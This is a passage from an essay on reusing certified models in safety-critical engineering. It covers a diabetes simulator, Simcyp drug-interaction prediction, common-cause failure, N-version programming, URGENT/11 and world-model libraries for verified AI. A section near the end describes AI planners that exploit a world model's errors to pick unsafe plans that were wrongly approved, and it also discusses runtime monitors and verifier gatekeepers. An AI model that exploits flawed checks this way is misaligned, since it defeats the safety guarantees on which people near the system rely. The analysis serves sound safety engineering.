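The last column is surprisingly restrictive for a device that people wear all day. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted the first two versions only for a single-meal scenario. Users could simulate several meals, but the results were unrealistic because the virtual patients responded to breakfast and dinner in the same way. Yet the 2009 paper illustrated the simulator by comparing controllers over three days with three meals each.

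Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues extended the model to whole days in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018). Earlier work leading to this version used records from 47 people with type 1 diabetes during 23-hour stays. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* reports that the model still left out exercise, which also affects glucose.

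### Simcyp and drug interactions

Certara's Simcyp is a physiologically based model. It represents organs such as the liver and gut, and the blood flowing between them, to calculate how a drug's concentration changes over time. One use is to predict drug interactions, such as when one drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down another and the second drug builds up in the body.

A simplified formula shows why a human study makes these predictions much easier. Let f be the share of a drug that one enzyme removes, and b the share of the enzyme's activity that an inhibitor blocks. Total exposure to the drug then rises by a factor of

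1 / (1 − f × b)

If a strong inhibitor blocks nearly all the activity, exposure rises 5-fold when f is 0.8 and 10-fold when f is 0.9, a difference that is easy to detect in a human study. If an inhibitor blocks half the activity, the increases are 1.67-fold and 1.82-fold, so a small remaining error in f has little effect on the predicted exposure. The company therefore measures the effect of the strong inhibitor in people and uses the model to predict the effects of weaker ones.

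EMA's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator*, which the agency's committee adopted on 24 July 2025, accepts three uses of this kind. They cover six enzymes or enzyme groups from the CYP family, which breaks down many medicines.

| What the new drug does | Human study the company needs | What Simcyp may predict |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on a CYP enzyme for its removal | The new drug with a strong inhibitor of that enzyme | The average effect of weak and moderate inhibitors on the new drug |
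| Competes for a CYP enzyme | The new drug with a medicine that is sensitive to that enzyme | The new drug's average effect on other medicines |
| Inactivates a CYP enzyme | The new drug with a medicine that is sensitive to that enzyme | The new drug's average effect on other medicines |

The opinion excludes predictions without such a human study. It also excludes other enzymes, drugs that make the body produce more of an enzyme, and interactions through transporters (the proteins that carry drugs in and out of cells). Certara included some of these complex interactions in its original data but removed them after the EMA's comments. The EMA also did not qualify the software code.

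Certara first proposed to judge accuracy by how often predictions fell within a fixed ratio of the observations. For competitive inhibition, 98% of predicted exposure ratios were within a factor of two. The EMA objected that this ignored differences in the studies' size and quality. Certara and the EMA eventually agreed on a statistical analysis of 220 human studies that estimates the platform's average bias and the spread of its errors.

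For competitive inhibition, Simcyp predicts an interaction about 6% too large on average, with a spread of 18%. For drugs that inactivate the enzyme, the bias is about 4% and the spread 25%. Suppose Simcyp predicts that exposure will rise 1.5-fold, and doctors consider any rise below 2-fold harmless. A rough calculation from the EMA's estimates gives a 3% chance that the true average rise exceeds 2-fold if the inhibition is competitive, and 9% if the drug inactivates the enzyme. With a limit of 5%, which the EMA uses as an example, the prediction would be good enough for a competitive inhibitor but not for a drug that inactivates the enzyme.

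These figures concern the average patient. Simcyp predicted only about half the actual variation between people in the rise in exposure, so the EMA excluded that output. A company needs other evidence if its drug is dangerous for the few patients with the largest interactions.

The EMA also combined data from all the enzymes, because it found no sign that accuracy differed between them. Its breakdown lists 93 studies for the CYP3A4/5 group but only 17 for CYP2C8, and none in which a drug inactivated CYP1A2. Predictions of CYP1A2 inactivation are within scope but rely entirely on data from other enzymes. The EMA advises extra caution where there is so little clinical data.

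A later company must show that its drug fits one of the three uses and that the model reproduces the results of the company's own human studies, usually predicting exposure within a factor of 1.25 of the measured value. The company may adjust f to match the strong-inhibitor study, preferably confirming the new value with a study of another enzyme. It must also report the uncertainty and judge whether the prediction is accurate enough for the decision at hand.

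### What the two cases have in common

Both regulators accepted a model for narrow questions, and both decisions apply to identifiable versions. In both cases, researchers could also compare predictions with measurements from people.

The validation evidence for Simcyp is easier to inspect than the evidence for the diabetes simulator. The EMA published the list of studies and the code for the statistical analysis, although it provides most summaries of individual drugs only on request. The diabetes researchers published equations and summaries of their comparisons, but the University of Virginia's *Commercially Available U.Va. Diabetes Simulator Accelerating the Pace of Research and Development* reports that one company received an exclusive licence to the technology.

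The checks in humans also come at different times. A trial in patients follows the diabetes simulations, so it can reveal that the model was wrong. The required Simcyp study comes before the prediction, which may then replace further studies. Doctors may therefore start prescribing the drug before anyone has tested that prediction directly, which is probably why the EMA insisted on measuring the platform's errors so carefully.

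### New versions and populations

The EMA's opinion applies to version 19 of Simcyp. At the October 2025 workshop, Certara asked in its slides, *Qualification of the Simcyp platform*, whether every later version needed the same full process. Certara (2026) announced version 25 the following March.

According to the EMA, the published accuracy figures do not automatically apply to a new version, but the method for calculating them can carry over if the uses and scope stay the same. The human studies also remain valid, so Certara or a drug company mainly has to rerun the simulations and the analysis. It would make sense for Certara to do this once, since much of the saving would be lost if every customer repeated the work.

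Unofficial copies are harder to control. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, a 2026 paper, tested a controller on Simglucose, an open-source version of the diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. The paper supports its experiments by calling the original simulator FDA-approved. Simglucose may well reproduce the equations correctly, but a company relying on the FDA's acceptance would have to show that Simglucose's results match those of the accepted version.

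Acceptance carries over even less well to a new population. The Simcyp opinion covers healthy Caucasian adults, but many people who take medicines are ill, and disease can change how much of an enzyme they have. An industry speaker at the EMA's workshop called this a significant source of uncertainty that modellers had not sufficiently addressed. Modellers can easily create new virtual patients by changing a few averages, as the diabetes researchers did for children, but they need data from the new population to check whether the changes are right.

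Certara's announcement calls Simcyp the only EMA-qualified platform of its kind and, in the same sentence, lists uses such as predicting first doses in humans and modelling special populations. The EMA's opinion covers neither use, but buyers could easily assume it does, much as they misread "SIL 3" on a data sheet.

### Controllers tuned on the simulator

A controller that performs well on the FDA-accepted diabetes simulator may still be unsafe. Developers typically try many settings on the virtual patients and keep the best. Suppose 100 settings would keep people at safe glucose levels for the same share of the time, and the simulator's estimate of that share has a random error for each setting, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest estimate will, on average, be about 2.5 points too high.

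In practice, the simulator's errors for similar settings are related, which reduces this effect but creates another problem. The 2008 version produced too little hypoglycaemia, so every team that tuned a controller on it could easily have made the same mistake of choosing settings that gave too much insulin.

Developers can keep some virtual patients out of the tuning and use them only for the final test. This shows whether a controller has adapted to the peculiarities of a few patients. Because all the virtual patients share the same equations, a simulator from another group is a better check on the equations themselves. For example, *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* presents a simulator that includes exercise.

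A human trial is a stronger check because its results do not depend on a model's equations, but early trials are often small. If 20 people use a controller for one day each, a problem that affects each patient about once a month has only about a 50% chance of appearing.

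## When many systems share one defect

A mistake in a widely shared component can affect everyone who relies on it, as a mistake in the 2008 diabetes simulator could. Suppose 100 hospitals each buy a patient monitoring system, and each system has a 1% chance of a design defect serious enough to put it out of use. In one case, 100 suppliers each write their own software, and their defects are independent. In the other, all the systems use one shared component, and any such defect would be in that component.

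| | Separate software | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of defective systems | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no system is defective | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that more than five are defective | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 are defective | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

Sharing a component among systems leaves the average number of defective systems unchanged and makes it much more likely that none are defective. However, the harm may grow faster than the number of defective systems. If one hospital loses its monitors, its neighbours can take the patients, but if every hospital loses them, none can take the others' patients.

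A shared component may also be less likely to be defective than separate software, since 100 customers can pay for more checking than one. This can reduce the total harm and still make a widespread failure more likely. If the chance of a defect falls to 0.1%, the expected number of defective systems falls to 0.1, but the chance that more than five hospitals have defective systems is still 1 in 1,000, roughly twice as high as with separate software.

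### Two channels with one library

Engineers mostly study this problem inside a single system, where they call it common-cause failure. IEC 61508, as quoted in Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, defines it as a failure in which one or more events make two or more separate channels fail concurrently, causing the system to fail. Ariane 501's identical units are an example.

The usual model of common-cause failure has a single parameter, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a channel's failures due to a cause it shares with the other channel. If a channel fails at rate λ, its common-cause failure rate is βλ and its independent failure rate is (1 − β)λ.

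Suppose a chemical plant has an emergency shutdown with two channels, either of which can close the valve. Each channel fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody notices until the annual test. If the channels are independent, the average chance that both have failed when an emergency comes is

(10⁻⁶ × 8,760)² / 3 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

If β is 5%, the common failures alone contribute

0.05 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴

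which is more than eight times as much. The choice of β therefore largely determines the result. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, IEC 61508 lists values of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment.

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest attributing 11% to 20% of failures in valves, detectors and other equipment to common causes, where an industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. The installations differed considerably, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment.

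Now suppose both channels use the same library to filter sensor readings, and a mistake in the library makes it miss 1 in 2,000 genuine emergencies. The annual test reveals the mistake only if it happens to use one of the triggering inputs. Both channels process the same emergency, so both miss it, and β for this mistake is effectively 1. The mistake adds 5 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴. A third channel with the same library would lower the total only to 7.2 × 10⁻⁴.

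The plant's official calculation would probably leave out the largest contribution, the library's, because IEC 61508 does not require a failure rate for software. An obvious remedy is to give the second channel a separately written library. How much this helps depends on whether the two libraries fail on different inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of that question. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of the same program without discussing it with each other. The program determined from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those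 of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

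Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer after rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the programmers' mathematics and thought the specification was clear.

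The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's output. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six versions, they found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the 64-page UCLA specification fixed so much of the design that it left little room for diversity. A NASA-led study of 20 versions, developed by a method much like UCLA's, also found that failures were not independent. Knight and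 Leveson clearly had the better evidence on the statistical question of independence.

The same data also show that voting works fairly well. A single program in their experiment failed on about 7 in 10,000 tests, while a group of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, or roughly 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 1 in a million. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for the 10⁻⁹ failure rates that aviation needs, and to calculations that simply multiply the versions' failure rates together, but they did not say that nobody should use it.

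*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 tests, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the technique. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Voting eliminated the isolated mistakes but had almost no effect on the one that many programs shared. Groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419.

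Whether the versions share a source also matters. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independence would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was less than 30%.

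### URGENT/11

A shared component can also leave a defect in thousands of separate products. In July 2019 the security company Armis (2019) announced 11 flaws, called URGENT/11, in the networking software IPnet. Six could let an attacker take over a device remotely. IPnet was part of Wind River's VxWorks operating system, which ran in more than 2 billion devices, although only versions 6.5 and later had the flaws. One affected product line, SonicWall's firewalls, had more than 800,000 units connected to the internet.

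Wind River released fixes on 19 July and notified its customers. But it had acquired IPnet in 2006 by buying Interpeak, which had already licensed the software to other makers of operating systems. By October, Armis had found the flaws in devices running six more operating systems.

Some of the suppliers could not say which devices contained IPnet. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft did not ship its ThreadX operating system with IPnet but thought some hardware makers might have added it. TRON, which is responsible for another of the systems, said developers chose their own networking software. Green Hills traced its exposure to a third-party add-on it had offered between 2003 and 2006.

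The FDA asked device makers to work with hospitals to find affected equipment, which included an infusion pump, an imaging system and an anaesthesia machine. Some makers had licences that let them keep using IPnet without support from the original vendor. The FDA knew of no patients harmed.

In December 2020, 17 months after the first fixes, Armis reported that 97% of the affected industrial devices were still unpatched. Armis sells products for monitoring such devices, so it has an interest in alarming figures. But ZDNet's *Urgent/11 security flaws impact routers, printers, SCADA, and many IoT devices* reports that, according to Wind River, most of the affected versions of VxWorks were no longer supported, which makes slow patching believable.

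The Urgent 11 flaws mostly did not affect Wind River's editions of VxWorks for safety certification, though CERT NZ's *'Urgent 11' vulnerabilities in VxWorks operating systems* lists one multi-core edition that may have been affected. VxWorks 6.4 and earlier were also unaffected, so customers who stayed on those versions were safer from these flaws than those who upgraded to 6.5.

### More users, faster discovery

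The usual argument for sharing is that more users find more defects. Suppose a defect causes a failure once in a million operating hours. A single system would run for 114 years on average before the defect caused a failure. If 10,000 systems share the defect, the first failure comes after about 100 hours on average, and one correction can fix all of them. If those systems instead had 10,000 different defects with the same failure rate, each defect would have to cause its own failure before anyone learned of it.

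However, failures continue until users install the correction. Across the 10,000 systems they occur at a rate of

10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01 per hour

which means about 7 more failures if correction takes a month, and 88 if it takes a year. For a large fleet, quick correction matters much more than quick discovery.

Users also find only the defects that their own use triggers. VxWorks had just 13 publicly listed vulnerabilities in its 32-year history, but four of the worst URGENT/11 flaws involved the "urgent pointer", a field in internet messages that modern applications rarely use. Years of ordinary traffic would hardly have tested it, whereas an attacker can deliberately set the field in messages to many devices at once. Armis thinks the flaws stayed hidden for so long partly because the source code was closed and few researchers had studied it.

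### Telling the other users

Aviation has a fairly complete system for reporting problems with a shared component. Under AC 20-148, the supplier keeps a list of everyone who buys or uses the component. Integrators report in-service problems to the supplier and to the FAA office that issued the acceptance letter. The FAA office handling the new project must also tell the original office about the acceptance and any issues that came up.

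If several projects use a component while it is still in development, the supplier writes a "Reuse Plan" that explains how it will keep them informed. The projects must use the same configuration to get credit for reuse, which also makes a defect report from one project relevant to the others.

An airworthiness directive can force operators to correct an unsafe aircraft. The correction may take a little longer when it changes a reusable component, because the new version has to be accepted again.

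The company that makes a finished medical device is responsible for recalling it. One faulty library can therefore lead to dozens of separate recalls, and each can begin only after a manufacturer discovers that its device contains the library. A software bill of materials speeds up that search. Some recalls are done by updating the software at the hospital, without returning the device to the factory.

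These arrangements fail when a supplier does not know its users. A company that licenses its code to other suppliers may never learn which products use it, and volunteers who publish code for anyone to download have no customer list. The FAA can require a list from a supplier that wants an acceptance letter, but not from a volunteer project that has not applied for one. The integrator then has to follow the project's announcements itself, much as IEC 62304 requires device makers to check anomaly lists.

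### When regulators ask for diversity

Identical copies of a program count as one under the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures, which pushes aircraft makers towards a second design or a simpler backup. Hauge and colleagues explain that Norway's petroleum regulations also require "sufficient independence" between safety barriers wherever a plant needs more than one. In nuclear plants, diversity is the main defence against common-cause failure, although it makes control systems more complicated.

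Knight and Leveson describe two early examples in transport. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. The crew can then land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways also used two programs for its signals, which turned red if the programs' outputs differed. The second program has to do less than it would in a voting system, because its output only has to differ from the first program's when the first is wrong. But the method works only where stopping or disconnecting is safe, and it still fails if both programs make the same mistake.

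The experiments show that separately written programs fail together less often than identical copies do, but nobody can predict how much less often. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates that critical systems need. An authority can therefore reasonably ask for diversity as an extra precaution, but it should not accept a 10⁻⁹ claim that depends on multiplying two programs' failure rates.

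Giving the second channel a different problem to solve is probably better than hiring a second team to solve the same one. Some of the 27 students made the same mistakes because they were all working on the same geometry. In the chemical plant, one channel could measure pressure and the other temperature, so they would receive different inputs and need different calculations. The channels would still need separate filtering libraries.

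These rules all apply within one aircraft, plant or device, and none limits how many manufacturers may build on the same operating system. Each of the 100 monitoring systems could meet every requirement for its own approval without its manufacturer having to consider the 1 in 100 chance that all the hospitals lose their monitors together.

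## What this suggests for libraries of world models

If a hundred companies used the same model of how pedestrians move to prove their delivery robots safe, one mistake in that model could undermine all their proofs. Certification practice suggests what a library should supply with each such model, and how much work each project using the model would still have to do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, for example that a vehicle must be stationary before it touches anyone. The verifier tries to prove that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least to put a limit on the probability of failure. The AI system can be an opaque neural network.

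Without a world model, engineers can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. They might show that a robot brakes within 0.2 seconds of detecting a person, but not that it stops before reaching them.

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of this table adds an inference about reuse that is not part of their scheme.

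| Level | World model | What a library could share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator and its test results |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | The generator and those tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Readable models and audit records |
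| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Models and proofs |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | No model needed |

One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterministic models, which describe everything a person might do but assign no probabilities. The verifier must check the specification against all of these possible behaviours. For example, a model might state that "a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 4 metres per second". This predicts almost nothing about a particular person, but it is easy to understand and true of nearly everyone on a pavement.

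They also argue that such approaches could spread their costs over time. Developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new AI system, whereas they could verify many systems against one specification and one world model. This argument is strongest when a new AI system goes into the same environment as the old one and needs only a new proof. But a library would also have to serve projects in different environments.

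### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds tools for this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

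In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains two changes to the programme. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled the programme's machine-learning part and moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and verification. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first application. In a post for the contractor HASH, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026) adds that the new thesis moves away from using machine learning to build world models. HASH, which sells modelling software, is still investing in that question.

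The revised thesis treats reuse between organisations as an unsolved problem. Ammann writes that verified artefacts must "travel across organisational boundaries with their assurance claims intact" if a regulator is to accept a supplier's safety case, or one team is to build on another's verified component. The recipient needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question. Some suppliers will also want to prove a claim without revealing confidential details. Ammann lists zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it), confidential computing and supply-chain security as starting points that all need adapting.

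These techniques mostly establish that a certificate matches a system. An FAA acceptance letter does that too, but it also lists the supplier's assumptions and the work left for the integrator, and no cryptographic method can produce that list.

ARIA also wants a database that can require a proof before it accepts a change, so that every stored theorem is true unless the proof checker or the axioms are wrong. It would record versions and where each item came from, which any library would need. But for a library of world models, the axioms would include claims about how pedestrians behave, and a proof checker cannot test those.

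ARIA has not yet decided who will maintain the open-source tools after 2027. Besides fixing software, a library's maintainer would have to track which projects use each model and warn them about defects.

### What exists so far

No public library of world models seems to supply evidence that a safety case could cite, but several projects have built parts of one.

The closest example is probably OpenWorld, a framework for writing world models as short programs, described in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026). A user lists the rules of a small world, such as a queue of hospital patients, and a language model turns them into code. The framework accepts the code only if it runs and never breaks conditions that the user has declared. OpenWorld comes with a benchmark of 100 worlds and a larger "world zoo".

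On three test worlds, the accepted programs matched the true rules in all 24 simulated runs of 20 steps. But "verified" here means only that a program respects the declared conditions and passes some test cases, not that it matches the real process. The framework accepted every program that a small language model wrote, though none followed the rules correctly in every branch. The lead authors work for Quome, the company behind OpenWorld, so independent tests would be useful.

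*OpenWorldLib* (2026) offers a common framework for running learned world models, which makes them easier to reuse but is not meant to certify them. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes something closer to a library of formal parts, for household robots. A core layer defines general concepts such as actions and objects, a domain layer covers a setting such as a kitchen, and each task imports only the rules it needs. A cooking task might import rules for electrical safety and food safety. Objects inherit properties from their materials, so a metal pot conducts electricity. This avoids a lot of repetition, although a metal pot with a plastic handle would need a more careful description.

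Developers could also share the structure of safety arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable modules in which each project replaces only the specific claim and the evidence. Each project would still have to produce its own evidence, which is the expensive part in most of the certification regimes.

### Which premises carry over

Suppose a company takes a world model, M, from a library to argue that its robot is safe. Its argument needs at least these premises:

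1. The company's copy of M is the version that the library's evidence describes.
2. M has the mathematical properties that the library claims for it.
3. Within M, the robot's controller meets the safety specification.
4. Whatever can happen around the real robot is among the behaviours that M allows.
5. The specification rules out the harms that matter.
6. M's assumptions still hold when M is combined with the company's other components.

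A checksum is enough to confirm the version of M, and the library can also record who wrote M, which data they used and who audited it. These records remain just as useful each time a new project reuses M.

The mathematical properties of M hold in every project that reuses it. For example, a proof that no simulated pedestrian in M exceeds 4 metres per second remains valid, but it is not evidence that real pedestrians are equally slow.

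A proof about a controller applies only to that controller, so a company with a new one needs a new proof. Better tools should make these proofs cheaper to produce, and others can confirm them with a small trusted checker. The expected savings are most plausible here.

The claim that M covers the real environment cannot carry over by itself. If E is the set of behaviours that can really occur, the claim is

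E ⊆ M

and E changes with the place, the vehicle and the people. The library can state the domain in which it tested M. Each project still has to show that its own environment lies inside that domain, as each user of a model under V&V 40 has to argue for its own context of use.

The specification may also depend on something that M leaves out. For example, a pedestrian model that tracks only where people are can support the claim that a vehicle stops before touching anyone, but not the claim that nobody trips over the stopped vehicle, because that depends on whether people have noticed it.

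Combining components can also make their guarantees circular. Suppose the pedestrian model guarantees that people keep clear if the vehicle holds a steady course, and the planner guarantees that the vehicle holds a steady course if people keep clear. Both guarantees can be true while the vehicle swerves and people fail to keep clear, because neither condition is met. Engineers can often fix this by proving that both conditions hold at the start and that, if both have held so far, both hold at the next step, but they have to prove it for each combination. ARIA plans a library of "composability results", which would presumably give general theorems about when such combinations are safe.

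Errors also add up. If a company combines ten models, each wrong in at most one step in a million, the combination may be wrong in up to ten steps in a million.

### A data sheet for a pedestrian model

This example and its figures are invented. A university runs an eight-seat shuttle on its campus at up to 15 km/h. The shuttle's world model has a pedestrian component, which uses each person's position to calculate where they could be at every tenth of a second over the next two seconds. The component allows for people running, but it assumes that anyone within 3 metres of the vehicle moves towards it at no more than 1 metre per second.

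The supplier puts the component in a library. Another company wants to use it in a knee-high robot that delivers parcels on city pavements at 1.5 metres per second.

| Entry | Data sheet from the shuttle | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version 1.3, with checksum | Confirmed |
| Domain | Paved areas in daylight; vehicle speed up to 15 km/h | Inside the domain |
| Assumption about sensors | The vehicle locates everyone within 15 metres, to within 0.2 metres | Has to be tested, because the robot's sensors sit much lower |
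| Assumption about people | Within 3 metres, nobody approaches faster than 1 metre per second | Fails |
| Uncertainty | Wrong in at most 1 step in a million, at 95% confidence, from 83 hours beside the shuttle | Unknown |
| Credit for "the program calculates the sets that its description defines" | Full: a machine-checked proof | Full |
| Credit for "real people stay inside those sets" | Partial: recordings beside the shuttle | None until the company makes its own recordings |
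| Credit for "the vehicle is stationary before any contact" | None | None |
| Remaining work | Prove the controller safe; monitor people's speed in service | The same, plus new recordings |

A reader who checked only the domain would approve the reuse, but the assumption about people fails because children may well run up to a small robot to look at it, whereas hardly anyone runs at a moving minibus.

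The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It stops after 1.2 seconds, having travelled

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.05 metres

In that time, a person approaching at 1 metre per second covers 1.2 metres. So the company correctly proves that the robot is safe if it starts braking when someone is 2.25 metres away.

Now a child runs towards the robot at 3 metres per second. They collide about half a second after the robot begins to react, while the robot is still moving at roughly 1 metre per second. The proof and the component's code are both correct, but the child's behaviour was outside M.

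The supplier could widen the model to cover people approaching at up to 4 metres per second at any distance. The robot would then have to start braking when anybody came within 5.85 metres, so it would hardly move on a busy pavement. If it travelled at 0.5 metres per second, it could wait to brake until someone was 2.3 metres away, but deliveries would take three times as long. A more cautious world model is easier to reuse, but it reduces performance for each user.

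### What an error rate of one in a million means

A world model may be useful even if it is occasionally wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification in the model for n steps, then the system should meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

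(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the shuttle, ε is 10⁻⁶, so the guaranteed bound is only about 0.37 after a million steps, or 28 hours at ten steps a second.

The shuttle will probably do much better than this, because most wrong predictions are harmless. For example, nobody gets hurt if the model fails to predict that somebody will hurry towards the back of the shuttle. But the proof does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, so it cannot support a stronger claim. To guarantee 99% over the same 28 hours, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁸. Showing that at 95% confidence would take about 300 million error-free steps of observation, or 8,300 hours instead of 83.

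The bound also requires the chance of an error to stay below ε at every step, given that there has been no error so far. If ε is only an average for each step over all journeys, the worst case is 1 − nε, which is zero here.

If people on pavements break the robot's speed assumption about once an hour, or once every 36,000 steps, the guarantee for a 20-minute delivery of 12,000 steps is 72%. Using the shuttle's ε instead would give 98.8%.

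Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying behaviour over shorter periods, after which the system needs fresh approval or moves to a safe mode. This makes each proof easier, but a million approved steps carry the same total risk however the company divides them. A monitor that detects when the world model is wrong, combined with a trustworthy backup controller, can reduce that risk. If the monitor catches 99% of the errors in time, an ε of 10⁻⁶ has the same effect as 10⁻⁸ without the monitor.

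Timing is the difficult part. The robot's monitor can detect that the child has come within 3 metres without slowing down, but by then the robot would need 4.65 metres to stop.

### Planners that exploit a model's errors

A planner may compare thousands of possible actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that this can favour actions whose results the world model predicts too optimistically. An ordinary program does not search for faults in its operating system in this way.

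Suppose a model wrongly approves an unsafe plan once in 10,000 plans. A simple controller that proposes one plan at a time will rarely benefit from the mistake. A stronger planner that considers 10,000 plans has a chance of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000 ≈ 63%

of finding at least one wrongly approved plan, if the errors are independent. It is also likely to choose that plan, because passing very close to people saves time. (Errors for similar plans usually go together, so the real figure could be quite different.)

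*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery agent that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the agent has seen no forklift trucks there. Delgrange proposes marking such routes as uncertified until the agent has collected enough data.

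A world model's good record with earlier planners is weak evidence of how it will perform with a more powerful one. The record depends on the operational profile, meaning the situations in which the model is used and how often each occurs, and the planner helps determine that profile. A new planner can change the profile even if the city and its pedestrians stay the same, which weakens the case for reusing a world model across AI systems.

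If M contains everything that can happen, a proof relative to M covers every plan, and a better planner has nothing to exploit. The danger comes from models that are only right on average, because they have errors to exploit. A data sheet should therefore state whether the supplier claims that M covers all real behaviour or only that M's errors are rare. In the second case, it should also name the planners that produced the record.

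Developers can make matters worse by training a controller inside a library's world model and then verifying it against the same model, because the controller may have learned to rely on an error that the verifier shares. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulated evaluation is worth more when the evaluator is independent of the system it evaluates. The diabetes researchers had a similar problem with controllers tuned on the simulator that later tested them.

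### Learned models and missing design records

Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to supply the world model where an environment is too complex to model by hand. Many machine-learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in new situations, and a learned model has no design documents that explain why it should be right. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish physics-based simulators, which may have explicit conditions under which they are valid, from learned ones, which depend on their training data and on how well they generalise.

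Certifiers are used to software with missing records, and can ask for the records to be reconstructed or for protection around the component. Reconstruction works poorly for a neural network, because nobody wrote requirements for its individual parts. Asking a language model to write the world model as a readable program would help, because experts could audit the program line by line, as for level 3, even though it has no development history.

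The newer standards for AI add requirements for data and training. Under EASA's non-binding 2024 concept paper on machine learning, an applicant who reuses a trained model should assess whether its intended behaviour, operating domain, performance and documentation suit the new application. DO-178C treats previously developed software in much the same way. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint effort by SAE and EUROCAE, focuses on aviation models that finish learning before they enter service. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with requirements for AI in cars, including how manufacturers specify and check their data.

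None of the three appears to let a supplier qualify a pre-trained model once for every later user. A company that downloads a model may also be unable to describe the training data at all, and testing can only partly make up for that.

### Sceptics and their critics

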